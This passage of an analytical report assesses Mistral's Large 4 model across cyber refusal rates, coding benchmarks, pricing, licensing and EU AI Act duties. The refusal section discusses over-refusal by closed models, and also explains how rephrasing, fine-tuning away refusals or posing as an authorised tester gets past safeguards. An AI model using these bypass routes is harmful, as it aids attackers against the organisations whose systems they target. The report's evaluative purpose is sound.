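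Booz Allen has something to gain. In the same statement, it praises the model because the firm can adapt it for its own clients. Its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls on the United States to speed up AI-driven attack and defence, which is the kind of work a defence consultancy sells. Mistral also chose which statements to print. The finding may still be true, but a customer should treat it as a reference from a business partner.

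Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group Orange, is at an earlier stage. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé à une version spécialisée* (2026) reports that the company will get early access to a specialised version of Large 4. It plans to start with penetration tests and technical audits, and to evaluate the model on investigations after an attack, where it would help reconstruct what the intruders did. Staff will keep control of critical actions. The partners have not announced a date for any service, and Orange Cyberdefense will still use other companies' models when they suit a client better. Its interest is so far only limited evidence of how well the model works.

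### Refusal of malicious requests

To measure refusals, Mistral took the cyber-related requests from three public test sets. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT consist of requests for harmful answers, while AgentHarm gives the model tools and a malicious job with several steps. Mistral averaged the results:

| Model | Malicious cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Large 4, October 29 version | 96.6% |
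| Large 4, preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

Mistral says 96.6% is the highest rate it has measured among open models. The lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro is very large, but the lead over Kimi K3 could depend on a few requests. JailbreakBench, one of the three test sets, has only ten requests about malware and hacking. If Mistral used each of them once and weighted the test sets equally, one different answer would move the average by 3.3 points, which is more than the lead over Kimi K3.

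Large 4 beats GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on the Cyber Index and on refusals, which supports Mistral's claim that the model can tell defensive work from malicious work. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the two models above Large 4 on the index, are missing from the refusal chart, so it is unknown whether Large 4 beats the strongest open models at making this distinction.

A refusal rate of 96.6% also means that about one malicious request in 30 gets through. A person can ask again in different words. If every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be:

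1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 50%

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse a close copy. But people who rephrase a request learn from each refusal, which makes their later attempts more likely to succeed.

The average also leaves out harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones of the same type. The index includes common tricks for getting around refusals, and it tests open-weight models without outside filters, as an attacker would run them. Mistral reports that Large 4 handles legitimate defensive tasks without unnecessary refusals, and the model's record at BB Arena is consistent with this.

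However, Large 4 didn't decline once when BB Arena had it attack 100 websites. These were practice targets, but a model often has only the user's word for who owns a website. The 96.6% applies to openly malicious requests, so it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to an attacker who describes a break-in as an authorised test.

The most important omission is the effect of further training, which can remove refusals. As Maier points out, none of Mistral's figures measures this, so the 96.6% figure applies only to unmodified copies of the model. A useful test would be to retrain Large 4 at a fixed cost and publish its new refusal rate and Cyber Index score, since careless retraining can also damage ability.

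### Whether refusals obstruct defenders

Mistral argues for a model that complies with security requests, since a maintainer who receives a report of a flaw wants proof before changing the code, and closed models may refuse to produce it. Vals AI, another testing company, also warns that some providers may refuse such requests even when the work is authorised. During an attack, a refusal can delay the response by hours. Hugging Face's staff encountered such refusals from Claude models after the July breach.

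Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, says companies can build their defences on an open-weight model without fearing that the provider will suddenly retire it (Ortiz, 2026, *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*). Pierre Stock told Nolan that closed providers may also limit how much a customer can use the model, which matters because scanning a large code base takes many tokens.

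The ability that helps defenders find flaws also helps attackers. If Large 4 finds a flaw in a widely used open-source library, the user can report it or use it against every organisation that runs the library. A crash is not a working attack, but it shows an attacker where to look for one. Attackers can strike as soon as they understand a flaw, while defenders have to write a patch and get everyone to install it. Booz Allen, whose praise Mistral publishes, warns in a report that a leading model can now carry out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself.

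Mistral replies that attackers already trick closed models into helping them, so refusals mostly burden honest users. This is only partly convincing, because tricking a closed model takes effort, can fail, and leaves records that the provider can trace to an account. Someone running Large 4 on their own hardware faces none of these obstacles.

Closed providers also address the complaint about refusals by checking who their customers are and relaxing the safeguards for genuine defenders. BB Arena's chart labels the models it tested with this kind of "verified cyber access", and Mistral took the same approach when it gave vetted partners a less moderated version. This works well for a large security company that already has an account. It helps less when a small firm that has not been verified discovers a break-in on a Saturday night. The provider can also withdraw the access later.

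A better argument for releasing Large 4 is that it adds little to what attackers could already download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores higher on the Cyber Index and solved seven times as many of BB Arena's targets. Criminals have no reason to prefer a European model, but a ministry or defence contractor that rules out Chinese software does, so such defenders gain more from the release than attackers do. Mistral can't make full use of this argument while Stock calls Large 4 "the best open-weight model on cyber", because the argument depends on a better open-weight model already being available.

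Every developer can argue that its model adds little to the last open one, yet the ability available to attackers rises with each release. The argument applies to Large 4 at its October level, but it would not apply to a successor that could do to a well-defended network what GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's test.

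## Coding scores, overall rank and cost

In its October 29 announcement, Mistral called Large 4 the "best open-weight model for coding". The claim rests mainly on two tests, where Large 4 leads the next open model by one percentage point or less. It is clearly behind the leading Chinese open models on a broader index that also covers science and office work. Its tokens are cheap, but it uses so many that at least one much stronger closed model costs less per task.

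### What the coding tests measure

DeepSWE v1.1 consists of 113 programming tasks covering 91 software projects and five programming languages. Datacurve's *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents* explains that the tasks are new rather than adapted from published code changes, so a model cannot have seen the solutions in pretraining. The instructions are about half as long as those of SWE-bench Pro, an older test, but the solutions need 5.5 times as much code, so the model has to work out much of the task for itself.

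Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 command-line tasks, from scientific computing to system administration. One task is to replace part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, so that a certain comparison runs at least 5,000 times faster. The instructions describe exactly what the program must do, and automatic checks determine whether it passes.

SWE-Atlas-QnA, a benchmark from Scale AI, has 124 questions about how existing programs work. The model traces the code and explains it in words. A second model grades each answer against about ten criteria, and the answer counts only if it meets all of them. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of ten or eleven criteria would therefore pass only about 58% of the questions.

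FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether the maintainers of a software project would accept a model's change to it. It was made by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the original tasks, spending over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds harder tasks and gives more weight to thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a model that fixes only the first may get no credit.

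Version 2.0 has 132 tasks. A change that fails any essential check scores zero, and one that passes them all scores between 70% and 100%. Large 4's score of 19.7% therefore means it passed every essential check on roughly 26 to 37 tasks.

### How the harness changes a score

A language model only produces text, so in a coding test the harness (the software around the model) runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. The harness also determines which tools the model has, how much earlier output it still receives, and when it must stop. If the harness shortens long error messages, for example, it may cut the line that identifies the fault.

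The same model can therefore get quite different scores on the same tasks. Cognition lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 19.3% on FrontierCode 2.0. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the 132 tasks in its own harness, Stirrup, and got 28%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 46% in both. The harness may not explain all of DeepSeek's nine-point difference, since the two companies may have used different releases or settings, but the difference is far larger than the gaps between the best open models.

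Mistral's DeepSWE chart for the preview has a similar problem:

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Large 4, preview | 62% | Artificial Analysis, in private tests before launch |
| GLM-5.3 | 61% | Matches Reflection AI's announcement of Beam |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 57% | Matches an Artificial Analysis result with the Codex harness |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51% | Matches Reflection AI's announcement |
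| Beam | 44% | Matches Reflection AI's announcement |

Reflection AI, an American company, had announced its open model Beam only a day before the preview. Franzen traced the rivals' figures to public sources, so the chart combines results from different test setups. He also compared the chart with the live DeepSWE leaderboard, which uses each model's best published configuration, and found that it "tells a different story". A one-point lead over GLM-5.3 amounts to about one task in 113, so a different harness could easily reverse it.

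To reduce this problem, Artificial Analysis lists combinations of model, harness and settings instead of models alone. Customers should also read each score as a result for the whole combination, because a company that runs Large 4 in its own coding tool may get better or worse results than the published ones.

### Results for the preview and the October 29 version

| Test | Preview | October 29 version | Who ran it |
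|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 61.7% | – | Artificial Analysis |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 59.4% | – | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 28.3% | 41% | Artificial Analysis |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | 19.7% | Cognition |
| Coding Agent Index | 49.8% | 48% | Artificial Analysis |
| Intelligence Index 5 | 25 | 26 | Artificial Analysis |
| Human rating of code, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | – | Surge AI with Mistral |
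| Human preference against GLM-5.3 | – | 64% | Surge AI |
| Dense 200, locating things in images | 42% | – | Reported by Mistral |

Mistral published most of these figures itself, including those that other companies measured. On October 6 it credited the preview's Terminal-Bench score to private tests by Artificial Analysis, but its October 29 chart labels the same score "selfreported". Both descriptions could be true if Artificial Analysis ran the test and only Mistral published the result.

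The clearest improvement is on Terminal-Bench, where the score rose 13 points, or eight to nine tasks out of 66, which is too much to dismiss as luck. The October 29 version also used 30% fewer output tokens, so it solved about twice as many tasks per output token as the preview.

Large 4's lead over other open models is much less secure. Mistral gives these figures for its rivals, crediting Artificial Analysis for Terminal-Bench and Cognition for FrontierCode:

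| Model | Developer | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large 4, October 29 version | Mistral | 41% | 19.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 40% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 31% | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 21% | 17.3% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 6% | – |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI | 3% | 2.9% |

Large 4's lead over GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench is less than the 1.5 points that one task is worth. Artificial Analysis averages three attempts at each task, so about two lucky attempts out of 198 would be enough to produce that lead. On FrontierCode, Large 4 leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 0.4 points. Kimi K3's score on the same benchmark differs by as much between sources, at 17.7% on Cognition's own page and 17.3% in Mistral's chart.

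GLM-5.3 nearly matches Large 4 on Terminal-Bench, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash nearly matches it on FrontierCode, but neither comes as close on both. This gives a company that wants one open model for varied coding work some reason to prefer Large 4.

The larger problem for Mistral's claim is that its charts omit Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two days before Mistral released Large 4's weights, Artificial Analysis reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model, open or closed. Moonshot had not yet released its model's weights, so Mistral could fairly leave it out of a comparison of open-weight models. But 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, reported that Moonshot planned to release them by November 4. If Moonshot kept to that date, Large 4 led open-weight models on Terminal-Bench for less than a week.

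Mistral's claim about Western open models is much stronger. Large 4 beat Beam by 18 points on DeepSWE and by 38 on Terminal-Bench, and beat Muse Spark Open by 35 on Terminal-Bench. Beam's 3% on Terminal-Bench is so far below its DeepSWE score that the model may not have worked properly with the harness, but no plausible correction would close a 38-point gap. When Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, it also saw significant room for improvement in open models, and "even more so" in Western ones.

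### Why the Coding Agent Index fell

The Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index combines three coding tests into one score. The preview scored 49.8% and the October 29 version 48%, although the later version did far better on Terminal-Bench. Three weeks of further training seems to have made the model slightly worse at coding.

The preview's score is the plain average of its three test results:

(61.7 + 59.4 + 28.3) / 3 = 49.8

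If only Terminal-Bench had changed, the October 29 version would have scored 54%:

(61.7 + 59.4 + 41) / 3 ≈ 54.0

This is because Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests. Its *Methodik des Coding Agent Index* defines version 1.5 of the index as the equally weighted average of DeepSWE v1.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, which is the formula above. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, version 2.0 followed in October. This version is still a plain average, but it replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode 1.1, an earlier and easier edition of Cognition's test. It also changed the grading of SWE-Atlas-QnA, with a new model as judge, five votes on each criterion and new wording for 127 of the 1,306 criteria.

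Artificial Analysis gives only the month of the change, but the numbers fit version 2.0 well. An average of 48 means the three scores add up to 144, and subtracting 41 for Terminal-Bench leaves 103 for the other two. If the new grading left SWE-Atlas-QnA near 59.4, Large 4 scored about 43.6% on FrontierCode 1.1. Cognition lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 43.9% and Kimi K3 at 44.2% on that test, so that score is about what one would expect from Large 4.

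On this estimate, replacing DeepSWE with FrontierCode lowered one component from 61.7 to 43.6, which took six points off the average. The improvement on Terminal-Bench added only 4.2 points. If Artificial Analysis had kept the old tests, Large 4's scores on DeepSWE and SWE-Atlas-QnA would have had to fall by a combined 18 points, which is very unlikely because the same training improved its coding elsewhere.

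The index changed again in November. Version 2.1 uses the harder FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks but stricter protection against cheating and fewer wrongly rejected solutions. If Large 4 scored 19.7% on FrontierCode and its other results stayed the same, its index score would be about 40%. Its actual score could be higher, because Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode in its own setup, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did much better than in Cognition's. A lower score in December would not mean that the model had become worse. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* advises readers to compare scores only within one set of tests.

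Within the October version, Mistral describes Large 4 as "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3, which it calls the leading open-weight model on the index. This is hard to reconcile with the same announcement calling Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. The more useful result is that Large 4 got its score with 47% fewer tokens per task.

### Two blind comparisons by human graders

Automatic tests can check whether a program works but are less useful for judging whether a programmer would like it. Mistral has published two comparisons in which people judged the models' code without knowing which model wrote it. Surge AI, a company that supplies human graders to AI developers, carried out both.

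For the preview, professional graders rated each answer from 1 to 5:

| Model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.22 |
| Large 4, preview | 3.74 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.40 |

The preview came second, about half a point behind Claude Opus 5 and only 0.14 points ahead of GLM-5.3.

For the October 29 version, the graders saw two answers to the same request side by side and chose the better one. They preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and to Kimi K3 on 64% of requests, and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 56%. They preferred it to Claude Opus 5.5 on only 22%.

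The two comparisons can't be used to measure how much the model improved in October, because one used ratings and the other used choices between pairs. In both, graders favored Large 4's code over GLM-5.3's and Kimi K3's. The result against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is less certain, since Mistral's announcement does not give the number of requests. With 100 requests, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, so a 56% win rate could be chance. The margin would fall to about three points with 1,000 requests, which would be enough to show that the lead is real.

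Mistral writes that it ran the first comparison with Surge AI, and Maier counts it among the evaluations that Mistral commissioned. Mistral does not say who paid for the second, but Mistral probably did. Hiding the models' names keeps graders from favouring a brand, but a sponsor can still choose requests that suit its model or publish only the comparisons that went well. Maier also mentions an internal human evaluation in which Mistral compared Large 4 only with GLM-5.3.

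### Overall rank

Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27. The index combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index.

| Model | Intelligence Index 5 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | Closed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | Closed |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | Closed |
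| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | Not yet released on October 27 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | Closed |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | Open |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | Open |
| Large 4, October 29 version, high reasoning | 26 | Open |
| Large 4, preview | 25 | Closed |
| Large 4, October 29 version, medium reasoning | 23 | Open |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 5 | Open |

The scores for Mistral's models come from Artificial Analysis's December 2 listing, which used the slightly revised version 5.0.2. The other models' scores date from the launch in October. Large 4 also scored 26 in early November, when Maier found it ranked tenth among the 23 models compared. Its rank may well have slipped since, because rivals such as Z.ai have released new models while Large 4 has stayed the same.

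The jump from 5 to 26 is large for Mistral, especially since Medium 3.5 was only six months old when the preview opened. But Large 4 is six points behind GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 20 behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Mistral was generous in describing the preview as competitive with the strongest open models. Mistral is more careful in the model card that Maier cites, where it calls Large 4 the best open-weight model from the West but places it behind the leading Chinese ones.

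Judging by the index, the October training also seems to have helped with coding much more than with anything else. Terminal-Bench accounts for 10% of the total, so a 13-point gain there adds 1.3 points to the index. That alone could explain the rise from 25 to 26. Rounding makes the comparison imprecise, but a large improvement in science or office work would probably have raised the index further.

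### Finance, law, office automation and images

Mistral based its claim to lead open models in finance and law on two tests of agents, Finance Agent and one from Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. It also tested the preview on AutomationBench, a set of 657 business tasks. All these results are from the preview, so a bank or law firm should repeat the tests on the October 29 version with its own documents.

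By December, Mistral's product page described Large 4 as state-of-the-art among open-weight models in cybersecurity, finance and manufacturing, and no longer mentioned law. Mistral may have chosen a different example, or another open model may have overtaken Large 4 in law.

Visual grounding means finding the place in an image that a description refers to, such as one valve in a technical drawing. Franzen lists satellite images, technical drawings and chip design among Mistral's intended uses. On a test called Dense 200, Mistral reported 42% for the preview and 41% for GPT-6 Astra, and wrote that the model surpassed "even frontier closed models". Maier objects that a one-point margin is weak evidence either way. A tie would still be a good result for a model that trails GPT-6 Astra by more than 30 points on the Intelligence Index.

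### The API price

When the preview opened, Mistral's product page showed two prices for each kind of token:

| Price per million tokens | First price, October 6 | Second price, October 6 | December 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.36 | $0.68 | $0.70 |
| Repeated input from the cache | $0.14 | $0.07 | $0.07 |
| Output | $4.18 | $2.09 | $2.10 |

The lower price was the discounted one. It is exactly half the higher price for both input and output, which matches the two-week half-price offer in Mistral's changelog.

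The discount should have ended around October 20, but the price returned to $1.36 and $4.18 only briefly, if at all. Maier gave the price as $0.70 and $2.10 in early November, and Mistral's page showed the same figures on December 4, with no second price. Mistral has in effect made the discount permanent, apart from a cent or two of rounding.

At its original full price, Large 4 would have cost almost as much per token as its Chinese rival GLM-5.3 ($1.40 for input and $4.40 for output) instead of half as much.

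### Cost per task

A low price per token saves money only if the model doesn't use many more tokens. The cost of a task is the number of tokens of each kind multiplied by the price of that kind. The following example compares Large 4 with GLM-5.3 on one coding task. The token counts for GLM-5.3 are invented, and those for Large 4 are 47% lower, as on the Coding Agent Index:

| | GLM-5.3 | Large 4 |
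|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 1,000,000 | 530,000 |
| Output tokens | 100,000 | 53,000 |
| Cost of input | $1.40 | $0.37 |
| Cost of output | $0.44 | $0.11 |
| Total | $1.84 | $0.48 |

Large 4 does the task for about a quarter of the cost, because it uses roughly half the tokens at half the price per token. This assumes that both models have the same ratio of input to output tokens, which may not be true of every task.

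It also leaves out caching. A coding agent resends the same files and earlier messages at every step, and Mistral charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input. Artificial Analysis assumes a typical mix of seven cached tokens, two new input tokens and one output token. A million tokens in that mix cost about $0.40 with Large 4, but would cost $0.84 without caching, so a provider's caching can matter as much as a large discount.

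Large 4 compares less well with closed models. On high reasoning, it costs $2.06 per task on the Intelligence Index. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 per task and scored more than twice as high. Large 4 is much cheaper than Claude Opus 5.5, which cost $10.04, and GPT-6 Astra, which cost $6.24, but GPT-6.1 Sol is a better first option for customers who only want good answers at a low price. Large 4 makes more sense for customers who need to run the weights themselves.

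Medium reasoning is probably a good trade for routine work. It lowers the score from 26 to 23, but it also reduces the cost to $1.41 per task and shortens the average task from 15 minutes to about 11.

The preview was much more expensive. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called the cost of running it its biggest weakness. The reported 63% fall in cost per task since then goes back to Artificial Analysis, which put the preview at $5.54 in October:

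1 − 2.06 / 5.54 ≈ 63%

By December 2, Artificial Analysis had lowered its figure for the preview to $4.21, which reduces the fall to 51%. The revision may reflect the small changes to the tests in the index, or new measurements of how often Mistral's cache works, which Artificial Analysis now includes in its costs.

Much of the fall in cost probably came from the price cut rather than from a more efficient model. If Artificial Analysis used the preview's full price in October, the cut alone halved the cost, and a drop of about 26% in token use would explain the rest. That is close to the 30% reduction in output tokens that Mistral reported on Terminal-Bench. If it used the discounted price, token use would have had to fall by 63%, which is much harder to reconcile with Mistral's figure. A company that runs Large 4 on its own servers benefits from the shorter answers but not from the price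 cut.

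## What the licence allows and what EU law requires

Customers tried Large 4 for three weeks without knowing its licence. When the preview opened, Mistral's documentation listed the licence as "Coming soon", as Le Recul pointed out, while the entry for its predecessor read "Apache 2.0". The licence released with the weights on October 29 was more generous than many had feared, according to KIberblick. Almost anyone can use Large 4 commercially for free, but companies that sell access to AI models need Mistral's permission. That exception means Large 4 is not open source in the usual sense, so Mistral very probably can't use an exemption in EU law.

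### The terms of the licence

Mistral's licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, is a modified version of the MIT licence, the short standard text that Z.ai chose for GLM-5.2. According to KIberblick, anyone may use the model, change it, train it further and pass it on, whether or not they make money from it. People who pass on the weights only have to include the licence notice.

Paragraph 2 makes an exception for companies that run a "Model as a Service" business, themselves or through an affiliate. They need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. A service counts if outsiders reach the model through an API or hosted endpoint and have substantial control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data.

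The licence explicitly leaves out two kinds of business: products that use the model only for particular built-in functions, and services that merely forward requests to a model someone else runs. OpenRouter, which offers Large 4, probably belongs to the second kind, since it passes its customers' requests to other companies' servers. Nvidia and Microsoft also offer the model, presumably under agreements with Mistral.

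### A bank, a cloud company and a start-up

A bank of any size can run Large 4 on its own servers to search loan contracts, and retrain it on its own documents, without a further licence. The bank should still check what the rest of its group does, because the affiliate rule could also apply to the bank if a sister company sells access to hosted models. KIberblick describes internal use as free in any case, so the risk may be small, but the bank's lawyers should read the licence's definitions before it buys the hardware.

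A cloud company needs Mistral's agreement before it can offer Large 4 through an API, whatever its revenue. Mistral can set a price or refuse, and this applies to European hosting companies as much as to Amazon.

Whether a start-up owes Mistral anything depends on its product. Suppose it sells software for lawyers with a button that finds risky clauses in a contract. The start-up wrote the instructions behind the button, so the model is part of a fixed function and the start-up owes Mistral nothing. If the start-up adds a chat box, customers can type whatever they like. The licence refers to "meaningful control over the inputs" but doesn't define where that begins, and KIberblick advises companies in this position to ask Mistral first. A chat box that only answers questions about the customer's contracts still looks like a product feature, while an API that customers can call from their own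 programs looks much more like a model service.

### Comparison with other licences

Large 3 is released under Apache 2.0 and GLM-5.2 under MIT, both standard licences with no such exception. The main practical difference is that Apache 2.0 includes an explicit patent licence and requires people to mark the files they change, while MIT doesn't mention patents.

Mistral has also used a different modification of the MIT licence, the 2025 *Modified MIT License*, which grants no rights to any company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the previous month. The same limit applies to modified versions of the model.

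| | Large 4 | Mistral's 2025 modified MIT | Large 3 (Apache 2.0) | GLM-5.2 (MIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, internal use | Free | Free up to $20 million of monthly revenue | Free | Free |
| Cloud company, API for customers | Needs Mistral's agreement | Free up to the same limit | Free | Free |
| Start-up, built into a product | Free if customers don't control the model | Free up to the same limit | Free | Free |

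Under the 2025 licence, a large bank would have to pay and a small hosting company would not, while the reverse is true for Large 4. Mistral's Medium 3.5 is also under "a Modified MIT license", according to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), so customers have to read the text rather than rely on the name.

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 is somewhere in between. KIberblick reports that only companies with group revenue of at least $20 million need a separate agreement with Moonshot, but that very large products have to credit the model in their interface. Mistral doesn't require such a credit.

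GLM-5.2's MIT licence lets Mistral sell access to that model without asking Z.ai, but Z.ai could not sell access to Large 4 on the same terms, which makes the comparison awkward for Mistral.

### Why Large 4 is not open source

The usual definition of open source comes from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has reviewed software licences since 1998. It requires that a licence not exclude any field of activity, including any line of business. The Large 4 licence restricts one such business, selling access to the model, so it does not meet the definition. Maier considers the restriction a reasonable business choice but also concludes that the model has open weights and is not open source in the strict sense.

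The Open Source Initiative's separate 2024 definition for AI also covers training code and data. Mistral keeps both private, so changing the licence alone would not make the model meet that definition. In a survey of model licences, IntuitionLabs quotes the Initiative's position that open weights "differ significantly from Open Source AI" because these parts are missing.

Large 3 had this problem too, despite its standard licence. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records no information about the model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. On the day Mistral released Large 3, Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of "open-washing", meaning presenting an open-weight model as open source and so drawing attention away from projects that disclose more. The criticism applies more strongly to Large 4, which adds a restricted licence. Mistral's written announcement of October 29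 calls the model "open-weight", but Mensch's statement that day, which Dotson quotes, began "Open source is essential".

Mistral does not seem to have explained publicly why it restricted hosting. In May 2024 it introduced a licence for research and testing only, which it presented as a way to balance openness with the growth of its business (Mistral, 2024). The same reason probably applies here. Mistral earns money by running its models for customers, and a cloud company that had paid nothing to train Large 4 could charge less for the same service. The bank and the start-up are less of a threat, and they may later become paying customers.

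### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate rules for "general-purpose" models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Large 4 is clearly one of these. The company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is its provider, and the provider has four basic duties:

- It keeps technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and gives it to the authorities on request.
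- It gives companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do.
- It has a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect publishers who have reserved their rights against data mining.
- It publishes a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but not the last two. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" gets no exemption and must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

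These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect a year later, nine weeks before the Large 4 preview. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Mistral's 2025 revenue was almost certainly lower, so its maximum fine in 2026 is €15 million. If Mistral reaches its revenue target of €1 billion for 2026, the maximum will double to €30 million in 2027.

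The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in May 2026. The amendments mainly postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The basic duties of model providers, the open-source exemption and the threshold for systemic risk appear unchanged as of December 2026.

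### Whether the open-source exemption covers Large 4

The Act treats a model as open source if its licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Act does not require open training data, so its test is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI. Large 3 would probably pass the Act's test if Mistral published enough about its architecture.

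Large 4 almost certainly doesn't qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption because of paragraph 2 of its licence. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines list restrictions that disqualify a licence, including bans on commercial use, limits based on the number of users, and a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for specific uses. Mistral's rule for model services is a clear example of the last restriction.

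The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one. The Act's introduction describes open-source licences as letting users freely run, copy, change and distribute a model, with conditions such as crediting the original provider. A veto over an entire line of business goes well beyond such conditions, though Mistral could argue that its licence lets nearly all users do nearly everything with the model.

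In any case, the exemption could not have applied when the preview opened on October 6, because nobody outside Mistral and its partners could download the weights. Mistral's duties very probably began that day, since a provider can put a model on the market by selling access through an API.

GLM-5.2's MIT licence does pass the licence test. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, may therefore have fewer duties in Europe for the model than Mistral has for Large 4, as long as GLM-5.2 does not count as a systemic risk.

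### Whether Large 4 poses "systemic risk"

The Act treats a model as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. Based on estimates from its hardware and data, Large 4 is probably above that threshold but could be just below it.

Under the law, the total includes the computation used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, which is text written by one model for another to learn from. If Mistral used its older models to write a large share of Large 4's training text, the total would be higher than the estimates. Mistral knows the real figure. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should calculate it to within about 30%, using the same two methods that outsiders use.

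A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Mistral must have planned the training run in advance, so if Large 4 did cross the threshold, the notification was probably due well before October. Mistral does not appear to have announced one, but the Act does not require companies to do so. The Commission is supposed to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but the Act sets no deadline for this.

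Mistral could also notify the Commission and argue that Large 4 poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. Its case would be reasonable, because the model is far behind the leading closed models overall and near the bottom of BB Arena's hacking ranking. But this would contradict Mistral's advertising, which describes Large 4 as one of the strongest models in the world for cybersecurity. Mistral would also have to explain why it kept a less moderated version for vetted partners. The Commission might reasonably be stricter about a model that its provider can't withdraw once released.

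If Large 4 is under the threshold, the Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of business users.

### Customers who retrain the model

A company that changes a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new version and take on duties of its own. The Commission's guidelines set the limit at about a third of the computation that went into the original. If Large 4 took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁴. At 294 billion operations per token, a bank would have to train the model on 17 trillion tokens to reach it:

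5 × 10²⁴ / 294 billion ≈ 17 trillion

No bank has that much text about loans, so customers can fine-tune Large 4 without becoming model providers. They may have other duties under the Act if they use it for something high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan.

### What Mistral has published

Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. The code is voluntary and gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework that sets out the level of risk it would accept, and sends the Commission a report on each model before releasing it. The report must cover the risk that the model will help with cyberattacks.

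If Large 4 is over the threshold, Mistral should have sent the Commission a report by October 6 and updated it for the October 29 version. Companies only have to publish summaries of these documents where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so Mistral could have followed the code without making any of them public. Mistral does not seem to have published a safety framework that covers Large 4. Without one, outsiders can't check whether the cyber misuse Mistral observed during the preview was within the limits it had set. KIberblick reports that Mistral plans to tighten the model's safeguards over the coming months, which fits the Act's requirement to keep reducing risks after release.

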